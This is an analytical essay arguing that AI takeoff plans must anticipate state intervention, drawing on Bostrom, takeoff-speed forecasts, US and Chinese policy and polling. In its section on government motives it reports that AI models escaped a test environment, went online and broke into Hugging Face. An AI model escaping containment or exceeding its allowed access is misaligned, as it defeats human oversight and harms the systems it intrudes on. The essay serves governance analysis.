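# Why AI takeoff strategies must anticipate government intervention

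## Takeoff plans and the missing player

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about how soon it might begin and whether it would last days or decades, but many have written plans for getting through it safely. Most of the plans concern frontier developers, the companies or institutes that train the most capable AI models of their time (at the end of 2026, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google). A plan might set out which tests a developer should run before going further, or how it should use a lead over its competitors. These researchers tend to assume, usually without saying so, that the company that builds the system also decides what happens to it. But governments regulate, buy from and occasionally take over companies whose products bear on national security, and they have little reason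 to treat AI developers differently.

### What a takeoff would look like

The process most likely to make a takeoff quick is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. Suppose a company has two thousand researchers. In January its best model writes most of the code, and people decide which experiments to run. By June, copies of a newer model propose the experiments, start the training runs, read the results and draft the next round, while the researchers read summaries and approve or refuse the proposals. The speed of research now depends far more on compute, the computing power the company owns or rents, than on how many people it can hire. The company sells an older model and keeps the new one for its own laboratory, a practice known as internal deployment, so customers and officials see a product well behind the company's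 newest model. The company's most valuable possession is the new model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model.

Anthropic sketched a future of this kind in a June 2026 report. According to Saanya Ojha's paraphrase in *The Capitalist's Conscience*, people go from building to overseeing a virtual lab, and compute determines the pace.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the mechanism a simple form in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book from which much of this vocabulary comes. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the design effort going into it, which Bostrom calls optimisation power, divided by its "recalcitrance", meaning how hard it is to improve further:

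dI/dt = O / R

At first, nearly all of O comes from the staff and the outside world. At the "crossover", the system begins to supply more than everyone else combined, and from then on each gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next. In one of Bostrom's examples, capacity doubles every 18 months while people do the work, and recalcitrance is inversely proportional to capacity. After the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and a thousandfold increase takes just under 18. By the same equation, the first tenfold increase takes about 15.5 months and the hundredfold increase after it about 2.5. Bostrom offers the curve as an illustration, since nobody knows how recalcitrance behaves near human level. But if the curve is even roughly right, most of the time an outsider has to act passes before anything spectacular happens.

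Writers define fast and slow takeoff differently. For Bostrom, a fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, in a short essay of August 2014 for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, count days to months as fast and years or decades as slow. *Takeoff speeds*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018), instead distinguishes a breakthrough inside a small group (fast) from a continuous acceleration spread across the economy or a large firm (slow). Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition is the useful one for thinking about governments, because a takeoff lasting days to months is too short for a legislature to pass new laws while it is happening.

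Speed matters because the winner might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. A modest head start might be enough. Bostrom imagines two projects six months apart, each needing nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader finishes three months before the follower reaches the crossover. For comparison, Bostrom lists six strategic technologies of the Cold War, from the fission bomb to missiles with several independently aimed warheads, and finds that the second superpower trailed the first by one to sixty months.

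Christiano doubted that a small group could get so far ahead. In a guest passage in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading guide to Bostrom's book, he estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to spend around $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, according to *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026). With that budget, the same calculation gives about fifty-fold. The comparison is crude, because most of the money buys chips and buildings, and fifty-fold is still an enormous jump. In the discussion under Grace's post, Christiano added that an economically dominant firm would be much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start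 seizing other people's without serious repercussions.

### How the state entered the argument

Bostrom had already raised that possibility in his chapter on decisive strategic advantage, where he argues that a government would probably try to nationalise a project inside its borders if it believed the project was nearing takeoff. A powerful state might also try to acquire foreign projects through espionage, theft, bribery, threats or conquest, and might destroy any it could not acquire. If the takeoff were moderate and intelligence agencies already regarded the technology as a security priority, the host state could take over or shut down any project that showed signs of starting one.

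He was less sure that governments would notice in time. In 2014 intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard. Some breakthroughs are difficult to forecast, the subject might become taboo or be seen as quackery, and companies might lobby against anyone who cast doubt on a profitable business. Even the Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort to build the atomic bomb, needed several determined physicists to get it started, and Roosevelt remained sceptical after it had reached full scale.

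Bostrom then gave advice that helps explain why later plans left out the state. He argued that private individuals can do the most good in scenarios where big players such as states remain oblivious. Activists may therefore wish to plan mainly for those scenarios, even if they think it more likely that the big players will end up deciding everything. Grace pointed out at the time that this advice overlooked activists' ability to change how likely governments are to pay attention.

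The advice may have merits for activists, but it does not carry over to a frontier developer. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that AI research was hard to police because it "requires only a personal computer". He added that projects needing a lot of physical capital would be easier to watch, and that an agency that wanted only to track the leading project could watch just the few best-funded ones. By that reasoning, a company with a twelve-figure building programme is the easiest kind to find.

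Cotton-Barratt and Ord came close to the same problem. They thought a slow takeoff was more desirable, largely because concern would spread through society while there was still time to act, and people might then do hundreds of times as much safety work as had already been done. They recommended that safety researchers concentrate on fast takeoffs, where there will be little other work and theirs will matter most. But they also recommended that people choosing a strategic direction not assume a fast takeoff, because their choices affect how fast it will be. The essay does not mention governments. However, a public alarmed enough to increase safety research hundreds of times over would also have alarmed its government, so the reasons to prepare for slow takeoffs are also reasons to prepare for government involvement.

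A commenter on *Soft nationalization*, an essay on the LessWrong forum about how the US government might come to control AI companies, gives a similar explanation. The commenter thinks the alignment community began assuming that humanity would be inattentive back when it expected a fast takeoff, and kept that assumption after its expectations changed.

### The argument in four premises

Put in order, the case for including governments in a takeoff plan runs as follows.

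1. Governments will care. As AI approaches takeoff, officials will see it as a matter of national security and national power.
2. Governments have the means. They hold legal and physical power over the companies, people and data centres on their territory.
3. Some takeoffs leave time. In at least some of the takeoffs worth planning for, officials have long enough to notice what is happening and to use their power.
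4. A plan that takes no account of this fails when they do.

It follows that a takeoff plan has to cover what its makers will do if the government steps in.

Someone who thinks government intervention will probably come too late can still accept every premise and the conclusion, as long as they think timely intervention is likely enough to be worth preparing for.

Seth Herd (2025) makes much the same case in *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with human-level ability across most tasks.) Herd expects national security officials to grasp what is at stake before elected politicians do, and notes that governments moved to control nuclear weapons, missile technology and cryptography once their importance was clear. By Herd's account, governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons dramatically and of missiles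 moderately, but failed with cryptography. That record supports the claim that governments will care about AGI, but it limits the claim that they will have the means to control it, because a government can give orders to a company far more easily than it can stop a technique from spreading once people elsewhere know it.

Herd argues that existing American rules on exporting military technology are broad enough to let officials intervene without waiting for Congress. Herd acknowledges not being a lawyer and relies partly on summaries by two chatbots, so this is weak legal evidence. The order Anthropic received in June 2026 is much better evidence.

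The fourth premise needs some care, since plans fail in different ways. Suppose a developer intends to use a six-month lead to study its strongest model before building the next. A government order barring half its staff from the model would wreck the schedule. A government takeover would be worse, because the new managers may not feel bound by the old ones' promise to spend the lead on safety. Other plans would survive by luck, for instance if the government only bought more of the product. Planners who have not considered government intervention cannot know whether or how their plan would fail.

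Most of the disagreement is about time. Herd reports talking to many alignment researchers who are certain that government will not intervene in time to matter, and to others equally certain that it will. Bostrom's fast takeoff, which would last hours or days, would leave time only for responses prepared in advance. Herd thinks only a quite fast takeoff could escape a government that had jurisdiction over the laboratory's staff and leaders and was fully determined to act. Some of the dispute is about when to start counting. Bostrom allows that outsiders might act before the takeoff begins if they believed a project was close to success. In that case, the length of the takeoff matters less than how early the warning signs appear. Whether a government can intervene in time also depends on its reaction time, which is the time it needs to notice a development, decide on a response and carry it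 out.

### The ladder of intervention

State intervention is any use of government power to steer, limit, compel or take over AI development, and outright seizure is only its most extreme form. The list below gives the main forms, from lightest to heaviest.

| Form | What the government does | Familiar parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Makes developers disclose large training runs, test results or accidents | Banks' reports of suspicious transactions |
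| Inspection | Places officials inside the company, with access to staff and models | Resident inspectors at US nuclear power plants |
| Restriction | Stops, delays or sets conditions on training, releasing or using a model | Approval of new drugs before sale |
| Compelled service | Orders the company to work for the state, or to serve it first | Priority defence orders under the US Defense Production Act |
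| Part ownership and management | Takes shares, board seats or a say over who runs the company | The US rescue of the mortgage firms Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008 |
| Nationalisation | Takes over ownership and control of the company or its AI work | Britain's coal mines in 1947 |

Governments can also apply informal pressure, short of even the mildest legal measure. Herd imagines a couple of officials visiting each leading laboratory to ask, politely and unofficially, whether they might follow its progress. Few companies would refuse, since they would know which laws the government could use next.

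Governments need not escalate step by step, and they can intervene in several ways at once. Soft nationalisation occurs when contracts, oversight, permits and ownership stakes accumulate until the state has most of the control without full ownership. A national project is a single state-directed effort that absorbs or replaces private frontier development. Officials could create one by nationalising companies, or by hiring them as contractors and leaving their shareholders in place.

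How far a government intervenes is a poor guide to what it wants. Some interventions aim to slow AI down. Others aim to speed it up or bring the result under state control, and a plan that handles one kind well may be useless against the other. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher (2025) distinguish the two in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. In the scenario they prefer, governments jointly build the capacity to stop dangerous AI work (an "Off Switch") and eventually use it in a worldwide halt. In their US National Project scenario, the American government races to build advanced AI and to control its development everywhere. They take this idea partly from the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who forecast such an effort in *IV. The Project* (2024). They rate the risks of war and of losing control of AI as low under the halt and high under the national project.

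The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgement, and both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long held that advanced AI is likely to lead to human extinction. A reader less worried about loss of control would score the two scenarios differently. Whatever the scores, an order to stop gives a developer time it did not plan for, while being drafted into a race takes away time and the authority to decide how to use what is left. The other two scenarios are a "Light-Touch" world much like the present one, and one in which states slow AI development by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Barnett and Scher expect governments to get more involved as AI becomes strategically important, and have seen no credible account of how the light-touch world could last.

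A single policy can also mix these purposes. Herd, who is undecided about whether government control would be good, notes that having fewer independent projects would reduce the chances of reckless deployment or malicious use, but that consolidating them could also set off a more hostile race between states. A government might close small developers for safety and then push the remaining developer as hard as it could.

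### Where things stand in December 2026

Private companies still own the leading models, and those models already help build their successors. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, said in an interview reported on 30 November that this kind of self-improvement was driving the recent leap in Google's models, and that people would still oversee the process. In June, Anthropic wrote that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable, but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for", Scientific American reported.

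The American government has meanwhile been trying several levels of intervention at once. On 5 June President Trump said it might take equity stakes in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). A week later an export-control directive made Anthropic switch off two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Around the same time, Anthropic had reportedly placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

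## Why governments would step in, and what holds them back

Different motives lay behind the American government's moves of mid-2026, and each motive leads officials towards a different form of intervention.

### Four motives

Military and cyber advantage is the motive for intervention most likely to end in capture. Anthropic's Mythos model does better than people at some cybersecurity tasks, and the company gave it only to selected technology firms and to organisations responsible for critical software. In early June, press reports described the National Security Agency (NSA) using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, according to *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published shortly afterwards in The Cairo Review. Officials who see a model as a source of military or cyber advantage have no reason to slow research, because they want the model to improve quickly.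 They also want their own agencies to have it first and rival states to go without it. They will use contracts, priority orders, secure facilities and export controls, and may take the model itself if its owner won't cooperate.

Governments restrict AI when they fear it. By mid-September OpenAI had disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment, got online and broken into the code-sharing platform Hugging Face. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) reports a similar scare at Anthropic. What officials need to restrict depends on whether they fear the users or the model. If they fear the users, they can leave research alone and limit who gets access. The June order on Fable 5 took this approach because officials believed they had learned of a way around the model's safeguards. Limiting access does little if officials fear that a model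 will act on its own. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation, so no limit on sales would have prevented it. A government with that worry has to intervene in training, testing and internal deployment, where developers least want it to.

The third motive is economic, and a government could act on it without any view about safety. If AI takes over paid work, much of the income from that work will go to whoever owns the AI, and governments will come under pressure to share it out. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) describes support for public stakes in AI companies from both the Trump camp and progressive Democrats. President Trump and OpenAI favour a version in which companies would donate a small stake, which industry sources put at 1% to 5%. Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, would make them hand over half their stock. Either stake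 would bring in money, and half the stock would probably bring control as well.

Finally, officials do not want a private company to be able to refuse them. This was the central issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026. Anthropic supported lawful national-security work except mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the military objected to a supplier ruling out lawful uses. Even an official with no plans for autonomous weapons could object, because the company might later add a third exception, its staff might revolt, or its cloud provider might cut off access during an operation. This concern gives governments a reason to compel the company to cooperate, find a second supplier or take ownership. The Cairo Review expects the state's position to harden as the models become indispensable.

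One government can have all of these motives at once, usually in different offices, and they conflict. In June the NSA was reportedly using Mythos while other officials were restricting Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The restriction may have reduced the danger of misuse, but it also gave foreign customers a reason to prefer Chinese models with downloadable weights, which Washington cannot switch off. Government ownership creates another conflict, because a treasury that holds AI shares loses money whenever a regulator delays a product. Sanders wants the public to own half of the AI companies and also wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, which would presumably reduce the value of the public's stake.

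### Four triggers

Governments can have motives like these for years without issuing an order. A Cairo Review article predicts that Washington will escalate in stages. The government first gathers information through reports, tests and disclosure of large computing clusters. Next it sets conditions on training runs and releases. In the third stage it works inside the companies, with classified development, secure facilities and a say over how they use their computing capacity. Nationalisation becomes a serious option only if these measures don't satisfy the government, or after a crisis. The article identifies four events that could push Washington into the third stage or beyond.

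The first reason to intervene is a capability threshold, reached when a model becomes able to do something that most experts recognise as dangerous, such as finding unknown software flaws, making it much easier to engineer pathogens, or pursuing long research projects by itself. The case for intervention is stronger if the developer admits that general release would be unsafe. This has happened in cybersecurity, where Anthropic held Mythos back because of what it could do. A company that has called one product too dangerous to sell freely will find it hard to argue that the government has no business asking about the next one.

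Loss of visibility, the second trigger, occurs when officials learn too late about a big training run, a jump in ability or a release, or cannot assess it for themselves. There is no public evidence that a secret training run has surprised Washington, although a well-kept secret would leave none. The evidence is stronger that officials cannot assess models independently. They reportedly heard about the Fable 5 problem from Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider, and testing before release remains voluntary. Nat Purser, whose institute wants compulsory audits of all frontier developers, said in an Associated Press report carried by the broadcaster WPXI in December 2026 that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful.

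The third is military dependence, which has at least begun. Reports establish that the NSA uses frontier models, but not that its operations would suffer without them. Even so, the Pentagon has already demanded assured access and resisted the supplier's limits, as the article predicts a dependent state would.

A geopolitical shock has not occurred. Such a shock could be a Chinese breakthrough, a large loophole giving Chinese developers access to computing power abroad, or evidence that a rival had integrated frontier models into its armed forces in a way that threatened the American lead. The Cairo Review found no evidence that Chinese AI companies were deeply involved in China's military industry. In early December senators questioned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, over fears that advanced chips could reach Beijing. Proof that large numbers of them had reached Beijing would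 come close to such a shock.

By December 2026, one of the triggers had clearly occurred and two had partly occurred. In response, the government had restricted one company's models for a time, set up voluntary testing and drawn companies further into classified work, but it had not taken over any company. This fits the staged path but only weakly confirms it. The article appeared after Mythos, so its first trigger partly described something that had already happened, and terms such as "military dependence" are loose enough to fit many situations.

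### What holds governments back

The economic benefits of the AI boom are probably the strongest restraint on intervention. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard explain in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that investment in data centres and equipment has sped up the economy and lifted the stock market, and that higher-income Americans are spending more as their investment accounts grow. If a president halted a large training run, share prices could fall the same day, but nobody would see the disaster the halt prevented. On 29 September, Trump promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). This restraint would weaken after a crash, because there would be less growth to protect, and the state might step in to rescue AI companies,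 as it did with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

Fear of losing to China similarly discourages restriction. Trump said in December 2025 that there would be one winner, probably the United States or China. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House of Representatives, warned in September 2026 that emergency regulation would make the United States lose the race. But the same fear makes capture more attractive, because an official who thinks the race is close has as good a reason to demand the results of a company's research as to leave that research alone.

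American policymakers also tend to believe that their country leads because private companies compete, and that officials would manage the technology worse. A takeover would also be complicated, because frontier developers have contracts for cloud services, chips, energy and business software, and because it would raise questions about compensation, liability, intellectual property, competition law and the constitution that nobody could settle quickly. But policymakers' preference for private control can weaken under pressure. The Trump administration, which generally prefers light regulation, has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel.

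Industry lobbying against regulation has a mixed record. In 2024 Congress seemed close to passing a privacy law with sponsors from both parties. Lobbyists for companies that use personal data to target advertising opposed it, and Johnson and his deputy Steve Scalise blocked it in a call with the committee's Republicans the night before the committee was due to consider it, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump moves to stop states from passing AI laws*. The technology industry then lobbied to stop states from regulating AI. Trump signed an order to that effect in December 2025, but Congress had refused to go along, and 99 of 100 senators had voted against one version of the idea, as Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) recounts. The industry has been divided since September 2026. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk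 have called for a slowdown, while Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg have played down the danger of AI escaping control.

Governments also lack people who understand frontier models well enough to judge them, and settled procedures for deciding what to do about them. The Cairo Review describes the Fable 5 decision as improvised by cloud providers, AI companies, intelligence agencies and the White House, and notes that officials gave neither evidence nor specifics. AI touches national security, jobs, energy and consumer protection, so in Congress it falls to several committees that rarely act together. Limited expertise may lead a government to intervene crudely rather than leave developers alone. Officials who cannot measure a flaw precisely may find it safer to block the whole model than to ask for a repair.

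### Would Washington slow down alone?

*Soft nationalization*, a 2024 essay by Cheng and Katzke, predicted that the United States, fearing China, would not choose to slow frontier AI development without an international agreement that included rivals such as China. Washington might limit particular uses that carried high risk and little advantage, but it would avoid holding back American research.

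The prediction has held so far. The executive order of June 2026 rejected any system of licences and set up a voluntary 30-day period in which the government can examine a model before release. In September, when three of the most prominent AI executives asked for a slower pace, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". There is also no deal with China that would change the calculation. The two governments put AI on the agenda of their presidents' summit in Beijing in May, but The Cairo Review expected the resulting talks, at best, to help manage crises.

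Cheng and Katzke's exception proved wider than they suggested. Officials restricted Fable 5, which was not a marginal product, without any promise from China. The order limited who could use the model and did not restrict training, so the prediction still holds as worded. But developers pay for training partly from sales, so a year-long ban would have slowed the developer's research whatever the order's purpose.

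Their prediction also assumes that the United States has a single will. In 2026 much of the resistance came from the president and the Republican leaders of Congress, and an election could change that.

### A divided Washington

Trump favours what he calls "self-policing" and signed a voluntary accord with AI executives at the end of September. From January 2027 he will face a Congress under Democratic control. Several bills, some of them bipartisan, are circulating on matters such as safety standards, independent evaluation and the ability to shut a model down. WPXI reported that lawmakers have not settled which of these ideas could pass, whether federal rules should override state ones, or whether the Senate needs a new AI committee.

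Both parties are divided over AI. In September, Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman from Florida, wanted a special session on AI, while Johnson, the Republican speaker, was telling lawmakers not to panic. Some Republicans have joined Democrats in proposing to slow AI development. Sanders wants a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, while others on the Democratic side would settle for tougher safety reviews or mandatory reporting of catastrophic risks.

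Congress can override a presidential veto only with two thirds of both chambers, so a law that Trump opposes would need many Republican votes. Democrats can still hold hearings, demand documents and attach conditions to spending bills that the president needs. They may find some common ground in the March legislative framework, in which the White House asked Congress to protect children, restrain electricity prices and respect intellectual property, but the framework has little bearing on a takeoff.

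Governments can intervene without passing new laws. The Trump administration rejects guardrails, but it used existing powers to issue the June order against Anthropic. A developer could conclude from Trump's speeches that his government will not make general rules for AI, but would be wrong to assume that his officials will leave any particular model alone.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Polls show strong public support for more government control of AI. The main surveys are Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which began within a week of the Fable 5 order; the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026); and a September AP-NORC poll, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

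| Survey | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, 18–19 June, 1,690 adults | In safety disputes between the government and AI companies, who should generally have the final say? | Government 49%, companies 15%, not sure 35% |
| Verasight, same sample | Support or oppose federal authority to block the release of an AI system "found to pose a risk"? | Support 81%, oppose 19% |
| Verasight, half the sample (849) | Support or oppose a senator's proposal to make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a publicly owned fund? | Support 69%, oppose 32% |
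| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 16 June–19 July, 1,320 adults | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | Too little 68%, about right 22%, too much 8% |
| AP-NORC, September, in the Los Angeles Times | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

The wording inflates some of these figures. The question about blocking a release had no "not sure" option, and it assumed that someone had already found the risk, which is what the government and Anthropic were arguing about in June. When Verasight asked the more general question and let people say they were unsure, a third did, and support for the government fell to just under half. Asked whom they trusted more to judge whether the disputed Anthropic model was safe, 30% chose the government, 14% chose the company and 56% said they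 did not know enough. The stock question also had no neutral answer, but its result was fairly stable, with 64% support in the other half of the sample, who read that the senator was Sanders.

Republican voters are closer to Democratic voters on this subject than Republican leaders are. In the Annenberg survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little. The overall figure was 68%, up from 65% in the spring, a change within the margin of error. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose much faster, from 49% to 61% in about four months. That matters to developers because a local planning board can delay a data centre without action by Congress.

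The public also wants things that conflict. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most of the 2,051 adults CBS and YouGov questioned in September wanted AI to slow down, though few wanted it to stop. Most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. The country can do both only if its lead is large enough for it to slow down and stay ahead, or if China slows down too, which is Cheng and Katzke's condition again. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. A politician who restricted AI for safety's sake would therefore have public support at first, but might lose it if people heard that a Chinese model had overtaken the American ones.

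People also don't expect the government to handle the job well. In May most Americans doubted that federal policy would ensure that AI is used appropriately, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*. In September 67% disapproved of Trump's record on AI, and about four in ten trusted neither party with it.

### Why China steers its laboratories

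The Chinese government has less need than the American government to take over its companies, because it already has far more power over them. The Cairo Review calls China's approach "state steering". Developers have to file and register their models, and regulators set data rules and conduct cybersecurity reviews. Officials influence who gets computing power and what state-owned enterprises buy, and they can pass instructions to companies through Communist Party channels. The state is also building more of the infrastructure itself. The commission that supervises the largest state-owned enterprises is pushing them to expand their computing capacity, and the current five-year plan provides for government purchases of computing services, evaluation of models and national monitoring of compute. Companies that rely on the state for computing power, customers and permission will usually do as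 officials ask, even if the state doesn't own them.

Seizing a leading laboratory could destroy much of its value. Its best engineers might leave for competitors or go abroad. Managers would answer to ministries instead of customers, and new versions would come out more slowly. Overseas developers who build on its models might switch to others. The laboratory could then fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power. The Chinese government seems to understand this. Its policy documents stress attracting talent, reforming pay and letting researchers move between companies and institutes, and a 2025 law reaffirmed the role of private firms in the economy. These documents are only indirect evidence, because they set out priorities for normal times.

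The article lists five conditions under which Beijing might go further:

- A company or model becomes indispensable and its owners resist guidance.
- AI causes a serious accident, widespread unrest or a flow of politically sensitive information that officials cannot control.
- A war or acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten the supply of computing power.
- American or allied laboratories cross a dangerous capability threshold while China depends on private companies whose incentives differ from the state's.
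- Leading companies come to rely on foreign data centres or foreign capital in ways that Beijing finds unacceptable.

Even then, Beijing would probably begin with tighter licensing, more Party officials inside the companies, compulsory government access, and control over the allocation of computing power. It would reserve formal nationalisation for a company that was both essential and unmanageable.

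The fourth condition mirrors a trigger on the American list. A breakthrough in either the United States or China could lead the other country's government to tighten its hold on laboratories at home, so a takeoff in either country might bring government intervention in laboratories in both.

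## Whether a government could act in time

A government with strong motives and ample powers to intervene could still act too late. If AI went from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it in two weeks, officials might take most of that time to learn that it was happening. How much this weakens the case for planning around intervention depends on how long a takeoff would last, how early officials would learn of it, and what they could do without new laws or institutions.

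### The reaction-time condition

A government's reaction time has three parts, and an intervention works only if together they are shorter than the time available:

time to notice + time to decide + time to carry out < time left

A government's time to act runs from the first sign that officials could pick up until people can no longer change the outcome, which the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls the "Point of No Return" in *Quickly, There's No Time*. That point may come well before the takeoff ends. For example, once a foreign intelligence service has copied a model's weights, a government cannot get them back by giving orders to the company that trained the model. The time to act can also be longer than the takeoff, if clear warnings come before it starts.

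The table shows the longest officials could take to notice a takeoff of two weeks, six months or three years and still act in time. It assumes, for illustration, that officials could spot the first sign on the first day and that the point of no return comes on the last. It also assumes that an order under existing powers takes five days to decide on and carry out, a new executive process four months, and a new statute 18 months. A new executive process might be a presidential order setting up a review body, followed by the rules and staff that the body needs.

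| Length of takeoff | Order under existing powers (5 days) | New executive process (4 months) | New statute (18 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 9 days | Too late | Too late |
| Six months | Almost 6 months | 2 months | Too late |
| Three years | Almost 3 years | 32 months | 18 months |

In the two-week takeoff, officials have nine days to learn what is happening, work out which company is responsible and confirm that it is real. They could not write a reporting rule in that time, let alone hire people to read the reports. They would have to act on information already reaching them, using powers they already had. The June 2026 order against Anthropic, issued under existing export-control law, was this kind of intervention.

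A six-month takeoff leaves the government plenty of time to issue an order, but a new executive process succeeds only if officials notice the takeoff within two months. If the point of no return came after four months instead of six, the new process would be too late even if officials noticed on the first day. Only the three-year takeoff leaves enough time for Congress to act.

Eighteen months is an optimistic estimate of how long a statute would take to have an effect. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. Four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology. At that pace, a new reporting law would come too late even for a three-year takeoff. A crisis might speed up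 the process, but most of this delay came after Congress had voted, so a faster vote would not have removed it.

Officials can also use a fast measure to make time for a slow one. Suppose they notice a six-month takeoff at the end of the third month and need four months to set up a review process. They would finish a month late, but if they first ordered a three-month halt, they would finish with two months to spare. This works only if the order stops every developer close enough to complete the takeoff, and if officials can keep the halt in place under pressure to lift it. If it works, only the first measure has to rely entirely on powers and information that officials already have.

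### How long a takeoff might last

The most detailed public forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI systems become superhuman coders, then superhuman researchers, then superintelligent, all in 2027 and only months apart. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, already thought this somewhat fast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion had slipped to 2028 by publication, though 2027 remained the most likely single year.

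The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, put the same ideas into a simulation. It tracks several milestones:

- An automated coder can replace a developer's entire coding staff.
- A superhuman AI researcher can do all of the research, which makes the human researchers obsolete.
- A superintelligence is much better than the best people at virtually every cognitive task. Specifically, its lead over them is twice their lead over the median professional.

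Between the first two milestones, "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results, matters most. Automated coding lets a company set up experiments more quickly, but the company still needs compute to run them, so faster coding matters less and less. Better taste gets more out of each experiment. Whether progress then speeds up by itself depends on how quickly AI's taste improves compared with how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

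How long a government would have depends heavily on the outcome of that race. If the first doubling of ability takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of doublings fits inside a year. If each takes a quarter longer than the one before, the fourth alone takes almost a year, and the takeoff stalls until the company gets more compute. The project's simulations ranged from a takeoff lasting months to one that stalled.

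Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, put the chance of getting from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year at 30%, and in under three years at 60%. The model's own figures were 26% and 43%. Lifland raised them mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. His estimates leave a 40% chance that the process takes more than three years or never finishes, which would leave time for a statute. A takeoff in under a year is the danger for governments, but most of the outcomes the project describes would still leave time for an order, and some for a new executive process. A two-week takeoff is faster than anything in the range it reports.

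Later work made the very fastest takeoffs look less likely. The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added the time needed to train a new model before its improvements can be used. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, also gave a quarter of the simulated takeoffs a minimum length of six months, to allow for unforeseen bottlenecks. Both changes are guesses about obstacles that even a very clever system would face.

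Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has concentrated on intelligence explosions driven by software alone, with no increase in compute. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated that such an explosion, if it happened, would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. They relied on trends in the cost of reaching a given level of performance, whereas the AI Futures Project relied on research taste. The two methods share many assumptions, so they don't independently confirm each other, but both suggest that governments should prepare mainly for takeoffs lasting months or years.

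The forecasters have been much less steady about when a takeoff will start.

| Date | Forecast | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coders, researchers and superintelligence all in 2027, in the *AI 2027* scenario | – |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding three to five years later than in the earlier model | Less optimism about how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated |
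| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 | New evidence on AI progress |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier dates again; progress at roughly 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027* | New methods based on coding speed and company revenue |
| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | Evidence of faster progress inside Anthropic |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) contains the early 2026 revision, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) contains the most recent. The November forecast also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. If both forecasts are right, the wider automation could follow the superhuman researcher by less than a year, and a government that waited for the first before preparing for the second would have very little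 time.

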